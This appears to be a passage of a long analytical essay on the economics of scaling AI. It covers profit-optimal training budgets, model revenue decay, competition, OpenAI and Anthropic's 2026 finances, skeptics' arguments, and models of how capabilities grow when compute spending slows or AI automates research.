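The observed growth in training costs is therefore consistent with an unchanging market if p is about 0.46, so that ten times the effective compute multiplies profit by 2.9. That is much less than the factor of ten that Altman's argument seemed to require, because efficiency gains now provide more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the first row, the best budget shrinks because cheaper computation leaves less reducible loss to remove.

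### The profit-optimal model

Sophie Hao and William Merrill derive the shape of the profit curve from assumptions about customers in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. Their developer chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t to sell. Quality is

q = min(a·n^α, b·d^α)

where a and b measure how efficiently the developer uses parameters and data, and α is about 0.3. Because the smaller of the two terms sets the quality, a bigger model gains nothing unless its data grows too.

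Each potential customer will use the model only if it reaches a certain quality. A number γ describes how these thresholds are spread out, and so how much more customers will pay for a better model. The highest price anyone would pay for a token is ω·f(q), where ω sets the scale and

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

At γ = −1, that price rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0, f(q) becomes the logarithm of q, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. For positive γ, the price has an upper limit. The developer must lower its price by δ for each additional token it sells.

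Training takes 6nd operations and each token sold takes 2n, so if a dollar buys E operations, profit is

t·(ω·f(q) − δ·t) − (6nd + 2nt)/E

When the developer sells the most profitable number of tokens, what remains after inference costs is

(ω·f(q) − 2n/E)² / 4δ

The square appears because a developer with a better model sells more tokens and earns more on each. The term 2n/E is a cost that rises with model size.

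Hao and Merrill use this to derive upper bounds on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow. They assume that E grows by a factor of 1.37 a year and that better methods triple efficiency.

| Demand | Hardware keeps improving | Hardware stagnates |
|---|---|---|
| γ = −1 (price rises in a straight line with quality) | 7.59-fold a year | 4.66-fold a year |
| γ = 0 (price rises with the logarithm of quality) | 4.11-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

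If hardware keeps improving, the observed fivefold yearly growth in training compute is compatible with maximum profit only if γ is about −0.77 or lower. If hardware stagnates, as Dettmers expects, that growth is too fast to maximize profit even at γ = −1.

The comparison mixes units, because the bounds apply to dollars and the fivefold figure counts operations. The cost of the largest runs has grown only about 3.5-fold a year, which is within the bound of 4.11. With stagnant hardware the difference in units no longer matters, because five times as many operations cost five times as much. But fivefold growth then exceeds the bound only narrowly. At α = 0.3 the formula gives 4.80, not 4.66, and it passes 5 when α reaches about 0.32. Hao and Merrill list estimates of α and its counterpart for data that range from 0.18 to 0.37.

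A larger problem makes all four bounds too high. Hao and Merrill represent a threefold efficiency gain by tripling a·b. But in their formula, the compute needed for a given quality is proportional to (a·b)^(−1/α). When α is 0.3, tripling a·b therefore cuts the compute needed about 39-fold. A threefold cut requires a·b to grow only 1.39-fold.

With this correction, the model's best budget at γ = −1 follows the power law from the simple case, with p equal to α. It grows about 1.8-fold a year, or 1.6-fold if hardware stagnates. At γ = 0, the best budget is roughly proportional to the logarithm of quality, so it rises by a similar dollar amount each year. Even if hardware keeps improving, 3.5-fold growth in spending is too fast for any γ that Hao and Merrill allow.

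That holds only if ω and δ never change, meaning that customers as a group would pay no more next year for a model of the same quality. But people find new uses for existing models. If the revenue available at a given quality grew by about 60% a year, 3.5-fold annual growth in training budgets would be optimal at γ = −1. At γ = 0, that revenue would have to grow almost 3.5-fold a year. If it didn't grow at all, γ would have to be between −1.5 and −1.6, so that the price rose faster than quality. Hao and Merrill rule out such values by assumption, because they treat AI like other technologies, whose improvements bring diminishing benefits. They acknowledge that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might choose otherwise.

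The results also depend heavily on Hao and Merrill's formula for model quality. Under this formula, a larger model is no better once the developer has used all available text, so cheaper computation only reduces the training bill, and the best budget falls as hardware improves. Under the Chinchilla formula, a larger model still helps somewhat when data is fixed. Hao and Merrill's formula also prevents their developer from saving on inference by training a small model on extra data, as real developers routinely do. Their economic model also assumes that data is free and that the developer has a monopoly, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

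### How long the profit lasts

The model counts a dollar of revenue the same whenever it arrives. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used weekly sales on OpenRouter to measure how quickly an AI model's revenue fades. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. Starting about a month after launch, a leading AI model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share.

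A falling share of a growing market can still bring in steady revenue. If the market grows at about the same rate as the largest developers' sales, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model's lifetime revenue is worth between 0.53 and 0.65 years of sales at its early rate. At the lower figure and a 60% margin, a model that is to earn $10 billion of discounted profit must, one month after launch, have annualized sales of about $31 billion. In the simple case, each tenfold increase in training spending would have to raise early annualized sales by that amount. But OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

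After a training run, the developer also keeps the data, methods and infrastructure, and may build several products on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 39 to 50% a year, much more slowly than any single model's share of revenue does. A run can therefore be worthwhile even if the first model built on it never recovers the cost. No developer discloses how it divides its spending between short-lived models and longer-lasting know-how, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

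### Rivalry

A monopolist spends only to improve its product, whereas a developer with rivals may also spend to stay ahead of them. Add a second, identical developer to the simple case, and a prize of $20 billion for the leader, such as a dominant position in a new market. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined training spending. The best budget for each is now

S = k/ln 10 + (prize)/4

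or about $9.3 billion instead of $4.3 billion. Each still has an even chance of winning. The extra $5 billion brings in only $3.3 billion from customers, so each is $1.7 billion worse off than if both had stopped at $4.3 billion. But a developer that cut back alone would lose about $2 billion. The spending is excessive for the two together and rational for each.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a richer contest in which companies also share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff. More competitors make each company more eager to race. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power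 to research. The result therefore shows how strong the desire to win must be to explain such behavior, but doesn't establish that companies' desire to win is that strong.

Competition can also reduce spending. *Power Couple?* (2026), which models AI developers alongside investment in renewable energy, finds that rivalry can make revenue less responsive to capability. In the example, this would mean a smaller k, and if price competition halved k, each developer's best budget would fall from $9.3 billion to $7.2 billion. Fast imitation by rivals has a similar effect.

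Investment that is excessive for developers may not be excessive for society. Holding rivals' strategies fixed, Zhang and colleagues find that the sales a developer takes from its rivals are worth about three quarters as much as the benefits its customers get without paying for them. By that measure, developers invest less than is best for society. The calculation leaves out catastrophic risk, which is the reason companies in Gan's model would gain from slowing down together.

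### Betting on a larger payoff later

Developers may also build capacity for demand that does not yet exist. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, describe a firm that must choose its capital before it knows whether a technological boom will arrive. It invests until the expected return on the last unit of capital covers investors' required return plus depreciation. If a boom has probability P and multiplies productivity by B, the possibility raises the best capital stock today by a factor of

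(1 − P + P·B^(1−c))^(1/(1−c))

where c is capital's share of income. With a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold boom and a capital share of one third, the firm should hold about 78% more capital than if no boom were possible. Wachter and Wachter obtained the figure of 2.7 by assuming that the large technology companies' investment plans are worthwhile and working out what productivity would justify them. Their estimate therefore shows what investors must believe, and it cannot show that they are right.

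Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait and see how demand develops. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, points out that the standard theory of such decisions predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment. Tan attributes this to preemption, because waiting is worth less when a rival may take the opportunity first.

Technology executives have made much the same argument. In 2024, NBC DFW reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly was the higher risk, according to Fortune (2025). By February 2026, Pichai was also telling reporters that growing demand for Google's cloud services already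 justified the investment, according to Fortune (2026).

A smaller company has less room for such a mistake. Amodei notes that a data center takes one to two years to build and reserve, so Anthropic must commit to it long before it knows its revenue (Fortune, 2026). Starting from $10 billion a year, revenue would reach $1 trillion after two years of tenfold growth, but only $90 billion after two years of threefold growth. A company that bought enough computing power for the first outcome and got the second would have about 11 times as much as it needed. The risk of bankruptcy therefore limits how much a developer can spend to keep up with its rivals, even when the expected payoff is positive.

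The largest estimates of the later payoff come from Epoch AI's model of the world economy, *GATE* (2025). *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year worldwide, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal. When Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty about how much AI can automate and allowed for benefits that investors cannot capture, the optimum fell only to about 15% of world output.

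Those figures are a poor guide to what a company should spend. In GATE, a planner sets investment to maximize everyone's consumption, whereas a company considers only the benefits it can charge for. Potlogea and Ho also consider the model's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Even if winning is worth $10 trillion to a developer, spending another $10 billion on training pays off only if it raises the chance of winning by at least 0.1 percentage points.

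### When returns pay for the next run

Profit determines how much a developer should spend on training, and it also affects how much the developer can spend, because a successful model provides money for the next run and persuades investors to add more. Suppose profit before training costs rises with the square root of effective compute, and developers always spend the same fraction of it on training. If efficiency triples, profit rises 1.73-fold and pays for a budget 1.73 times as large. The larger budget raises profit by another factor of 1.32, which again pays for more training. These steps get smaller and together multiply both profit and the budget by three. If profit rose in direct proportion to effective compute, the steps would not shrink, and spending would grow until chips, electricity or customers ran out.

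Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that it is hard to locate the point where more investment stops being profitable, because it depends on what AI itself earns and on how those earnings turn into more effective compute and better models. They expect cost to be a major obstacle if progress comes only from scaling, but perhaps a minor one if it comes mainly from better algorithms, because capability and revenue could then grow faster than the spending they require.

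A developer could try to estimate how strong the feedback is by comparing the profits of successive models with their effective compute. But later models also sell into a larger market, so the comparison would attribute some of the profit from additional customers to scaling. To separate the two effects, the developer would need to know how much the same customers would have paid for the older and newer models at the same time.

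## Whether revenue can support the spending

In late 2026 Anthropic was close to breaking even, while OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. People debating whether these finances can support further scaling often confuse three very different amounts: the cost of one training run, a developer's yearly compute bill and the whole industry's capital expenditure.

### From one training run to an industry

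The training run is by far the smallest of these costs. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. That is more computation than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. At the same rates, Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million.

A developer's compute bill also covers experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and serving customers. Anthropic's bill rose 3.8-fold in a year, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The third-quarter bill was nearly $10 billion, so a $140 million run would have been about 1.4% of it.

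Capital expenditure is even larger. *X-raying OpenAI's unit economics*, from the newsletter Exponential View, puts the large technology companies' commitments for 2026 at $650 billion. Much of this goes to the chipmaker Nvidia. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia had quarterly net income of $65.3 billion and that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, less than half of Nvidia's net income.

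These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some chips more than once. When a cloud company buys chips from Nvidia and rents them to a developer, the purchase counts as capital expenditure and the rent is part of the developer's compute bill. Google and Meta also use many of their chips for their own search, advertising and other products, so AI developers' customers do not have to pay for all of them.

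The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the data center investments as a bet that computing power will remain important. It says progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030, for example because data or energy runs short.

### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies report an adjusted operating result that excludes stock-based pay, and Anthropic's also excludes charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. OpenAI's figures in the table come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and Anthropic's come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic's dollar results are calculated from its revenue and margins.

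| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $2.5 billion | 15% |

OpenAI's margin improved, but its costs rose by $4.1 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The third-quarter loss would be $2.6 billion larger with stock-based pay included.

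The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does.

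OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, The Wall Street Journal reported, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If sales stayed at that rate throughout the fourth quarter, the company would take in $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. But it would enter 2027 with annualized revenue no higher than in September, after what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes as aggressive price cuts.

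Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Kanchwala's report on its filing for a stock market listing, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The ratio of revenue to this spending then improved quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the ratio for two of the quarters below, and the rest are based on the company's other published totals.

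| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | $1.70 |

Each extra dollar of compute spending came with about $3 of extra revenue between the first and second quarters, but only about $1.20 between the second and third. Part of that drop reflects prices rather than diminishing returns. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute at short notice, and said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also said that price reductions and discounts had lowered its revenue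 by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In addition, research compute brings in revenue only later, if at all.

Anthropic's profit margin depends on which compute counts as a cost of sales. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year, against $16.3 billion of revenue. That gives a margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. At least $6.5 billion of the compute bill must therefore have gone to research and other uses. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but that exceeds the entire compute bill, so it probably includes salaries.) If we subtract all compute from second-quarter revenue, the margin is 52%.

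Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over the two decades that Rijo mentions, this would be $45 billion a year, only slightly more than the company's third-quarter rate. But payments are unlikely to be even, and Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts that its October filing described in detail. Its customers have much more freedom, since most pay by use and many can leave at short notice.

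Anthropic has time to adjust. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### Why GPT-5 did not repay its development

A model can earn more than it costs to run and still lose money over its lifetime. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, worked through the case of GPT-5 for Epoch AI. They had no accounts for the model alone, so they counted everything OpenAI sold between GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. These are their estimates as revised in March 2026:

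| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Compute to serve paying and free users | −$4.3 billion |
| **Gross profit** | **$1.8 billion** |
| Staff, excluding research | −$1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | −$0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −$0.2 billion |
| **Operating result before research** | **−$0.1 billion** |

OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues leave out this payment because it splits revenue between two companies and does not reflect the cost of running a model.

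They then compared the gross profit with the cost of development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months between releasing o3 in April and releasing GPT-5. GPT-5's gross profit of $1.8 billion repays little more than a third of this. At $450 million a month, the model would have needed about 11 months to repay the full amount, but OpenAI replaced it after four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

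Whether the gross profit covers GPT-5's development depends almost entirely on what counts as development. At the rates above, the training run would have cost about $90 million, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the model's size. The gross profit would cover that 20 times over. But producing GPT-5 also required research, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to decide which research to attribute to the model. Including the work on o1 and o3 would raise the development cost, while attributing some of the research to later models would lower it.

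Free users also reduce OpenAI's gross margin because they account for 40 to 50% of its inference compute. Without them, the margin would have been nearly 60% or more instead of 30%, but OpenAI would have had fewer people to turn into subscribers or show ads to. To repay $5 billion in four months on the same revenue, OpenAI would have needed a margin of 82%. Anthropic reported a margin of about 82% in the first half of 2026, but that figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's if it leaves out compute for free users.

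### The skeptics and the reply

In the June 2024 essay *AI's $600B Question*, David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, estimated how much revenue AI would need. He doubled Nvidia's expected data center sales of $150 billion a year because chips were about half the cost of a data center. He then doubled the result again, to $600 billion, so that companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin.

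Nvidia's data center sales have since reached about $430 billion a year, so the same formula now gives $1.7 trillion in required revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. This comparison overstates the shortfall because the chips can generate revenue for several years. Spread over five years, $1.7 trillion is about $345 billion a year. But companies buy more chips every year, and each year's purchases require additional revenue.

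Ed Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of the industry, argues in *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) that AI needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to survive, and that this revenue will not arrive. Developers have planned 190 gigawatts of data centers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Zitron gives the total as $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but at Huang's figures 190 gigawatts would cost $15 trillion to $19 trillion. Many of those data centers may never be built, since building them all would take 15 years or more at $1 trillion a year.

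Zitron's argument about financing is stronger. He estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion of data center debt a year and would have to provide two to four times as much. Google raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta was considering a sale of its own. The economist Paul Kedrosky took this as a sign that debt was becoming harder to obtain, but it could also mean that share prices were high enough to make selling shares attractive.

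Another of Zitron's tests is now out of date. He wrote in June that Anthropic needed to reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for its compute. Reaching that from the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year requires annual growth of less than 40%, which is modest for a company that grew by 47% in one quarter. But Zitron counted $375 billion in commitments, and Anthropic has since reported more than twice that, so the revenue it needs has presumably risen too.

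Zitron also argued that OpenAI loses money on its typical customer. The newsletter Obsolete disputes this, citing OpenAI's own accounts. A company that loses money on each customer loses more as it grows, while one that spends its profits on research can eventually outgrow that cost. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, from documents Zitron obtained, that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 support Obsolete, since they show that OpenAI made a gross profit even after paying to serve its free users.

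AI companies also rely on this when they reply that their losses reflect investment in the next model. Suppose, following Dubach's summary of Amodei's argument, that a $100 million model brings in $200 million the next year and that each model costs ten times as much as the last. In the second year the company takes in $200 million, spends $1 billion on the next model and loses $800 million. In the third it takes in $2 billion, spends $10 billion and loses $8 billion. The losses grow tenfold even though each model brings in twice what it cost. If spending then stayed at $10 billion, the company would take in $20 billion in the fourth year and make a profit of $10 billion.

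Anthropic's adjusted result turned positive while its compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year, which gives this reply some support. OpenAI's accounts do not yet support it.

The weak point is the last step, where the company stops raising its budget and keeps its customers. Customers move to newer models quickly, so a developer that paused alone would soon be selling an outdated product. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. If that is right, much of its research spending is a cost of staying in business, like maintenance, and investors should not expect it to disappear.

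### Who is paying

Adoption figures are mixed evidence of demand. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as in its previous survey.

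Growth in the number of US businesses using AI could, by itself, increase revenue in the United States at most fourfold. But spending per customer has grown by much more than that. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that for every $1 customers paid a year earlier, the same customers were now paying about $9. Total revenue grew roughly twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure is typical of all its customers, nearly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier.

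Heavier use by existing customers is therefore the main source of growth. This is compatible with McKinsey's flat figure, because McKinsey asks only whether AI affects profit at all, so a company whose gain rose from 1% to 10% would count the same in both years. Still, companies that see no effect on profit have less reason to keep multiplying their spending. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that customers' total spending must keep rising for AI companies to become profitable, even as unit costs fall.

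Reliance on a few large customers adds to the risk. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion together. Some investors guess that they are the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which also offer rival models and could switch easily. Anthropic now earns $1.1 billion in less than a week, so losing that amount would no longer do much harm, but the two customers' spending may have grown along with everyone else's. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier, which suggests that its revenue had become less concentrated.

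The hardware side is more exposed. Zitron notes that three direct customers supplied 54% of Nvidia's revenue. He thinks they are Taiwanese manufacturers that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Meta. If so, a change of plan at any one of those three companies would affect the whole supply chain.

### Power and sites

Electricity is a smaller part of the cost of compute than public debate suggests. The investor Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If that is a yearly figure and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt running all year uses about $0.7 million of electricity, or 5 to 7% of the total. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total by the same percentage. Patel says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, which would easily cover the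 increase.

A delay in getting power can cost far more than the electricity itself. At Huang's prices, a one-gigawatt data center requires at least $80 billion of investment. If it sits finished but without power for a year, and investors require a return of 8%, the delay costs $6.4 billion, about nine times the site's yearly electricity bill. A company can avoid most of that by ordering the chips late, since chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the investment, but it still loses the revenue.

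Local opposition is making such delays more likely. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, across 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organization Capital B. Opponents of data centers cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. OpenAI responded by vowing to build more data centers, Futurism reported.

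Companies can try to win acceptance by offering favorable terms. In August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to cover the infrastructure and energy costs of its project in Georgia, conserve water with a closed-loop system and submit to a yearly independent audit. Electricity is such a small share of the cost that companies can afford terms like these. The votes are a greater threat where they block construction and push companies toward places with less available power.

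### Three more years of growth

If costs kept growing at recent rates for three more years, the gap between the amounts would widen further. OpenAI's rate below is especially uncertain because it comes from a single quarter.

| | Late 2026 | Growth per year | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | 3.5-fold | $6 billion |
| OpenAI's yearly operating costs | $84 billion | 2.4-fold | $1.2 trillion |
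| Anthropic's yearly compute bill | $40 billion | 3.8-fold | $2.2 trillion |
| Nvidia's yearly data center sales | $430 billion | 2-fold | $3.4 trillion |

To break even at the end of that period, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 3.1-fold every year, slightly faster than it did in the year to September 2026. Anthropic's would have to grow 3.2-fold a year to pay for compute alone, and in the third quarter it was still growing faster than that. But the two companies would need combined revenue of $3.4 trillion a year, which is hard to believe because it is about 7% of what all the world's workers earn.

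Investors appear to expect much less. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a $965 billion valuation, which means growing 50 to 60% a year from the third-quarter rate. By October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. If the required revenue also doubles, it would have to grow 80 to 90% a year.

A compute bill growing 80 to 90% a year would reach $230 billion to $275 billion after three years, about a tenth of the amount in the table. One $6 billion training run would still be less than 3% of that. On those expectations, revenue could support 3.5-fold yearly growth in the cost of individual runs for three more years, but it could not support the rest of Anthropic's compute spending if that kept growing at its recent rate.

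## Whether capabilities would keep growing if spending stopped growing

If developers stopped raising their budgets, cheaper computation and better methods would still improve their models. Together, these would increase effective compute about 4.3-fold a year, by the first section's estimate, if methods kept improving as fast as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that methods would improve more slowly, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, which also need compute. The main way to avoid this slowdown would be for AI to do the research itself.

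### Why better methods need compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A·C)

The second comes from the economics of innovation, with compute for experiments, E, as the only input to research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed amount of experiment compute would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With a positive β, each percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. Efficiency then settles, within months, into a growth rate of

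(λ/β) × growth rate of E

so it can keep up a steady pace only if experiment compute keeps growing.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law and that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half the rate of fivefold growth is 2.2-fold growth.)

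To check the power law, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same methods. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with training compute in nearly straight lines. A single slope of about 0.45 fitted all of them fairly well, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. This evidence is modest because it covers only two families, the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten a little at the top.

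Applied to the growth rates in the first section, the model gives these yearly changes:

| | Compute | Methods | Effective compute | Time horizon | Doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| Spending stops growing, methods unaffected | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Spending stops growing, methods slow too | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 31 months |

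Most of the slowdown in the last row comes from methods improving more slowly. Hiring more researchers would not prevent this. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

The paper's projection assumes a milder slowdown, based on OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% success on them seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time needed to reach them comes after growth slows. If the flattening within the two model families is real, even the week-long horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

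### The projections and 2026

The projected slowdown starts in 2028, so 2026 cannot test it. It does test the link between compute and horizons, and horizons grew much faster than the link allows. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week. A work week is about two doublings short of a work month, so the old trend would have reached it in late 2027 or 2028. (METR has changed its tasks since then, and the title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".)

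Compute has grown more slowly than the model implies. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, compute should have grown about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold, but Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 3.8-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, slightly less than its average yearly growth between 2023 and 2025.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, suggests that developers were getting fast gains from RL while it was still cheap, in which case the model could still hold in the long run. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of spending, but it had not slowed by November. Cotra and Denain also measured OpenAI's pretraining loss and found that it began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026. RL cannot explain that change, although a delayed catch-up could.

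The slowdown in spending may also come later than OpenAI forecast in 2025, because fast revenue growth is giving companies more money for compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the article's publication. But OpenAI's annualized revenue barely moved in October and November, so full-year growth may be lower.

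### When automated research sustains itself

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that a developer could make up for a lack of new compute by having vast numbers of AI systems do the research.

Other industries have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady rate only because the industry added researchers about as fast as each one's output fell.

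Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could supply enough research effort by itself. They work with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in human staff or compute if

e₁ + e₂·e₃ > 1

The first term, e₁, is the direct effect of today's efficiency on the rate of new improvements. It is well below 1 in the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied. The second term is AI's contribution, where e₃ measures how much AI's capabilities rise when methods improve, and e₂ measures how much those capabilities speed up research.

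Suppose efficiency rises by 10%. If this directly raises the flow of improvements by 4%, and better AI researchers add another 3%, the flow is 7% larger. But efficiency now starts from a base that is 10% larger, so it grows by a smaller percentage than before. If AI adds 8% instead of 3%, the flow rises by 12% and growth speeds up. The difference builds up quickly if the first tripling of efficiency takes a year:

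| Sum of elasticities | First tripling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 17 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |

In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after about five years, which suggests that the elasticities cannot stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to fall if research runs short of something that AI cannot replace, such as experiment compute, data or human judgment. Acceleration could therefore end before efficiency had risen very much.

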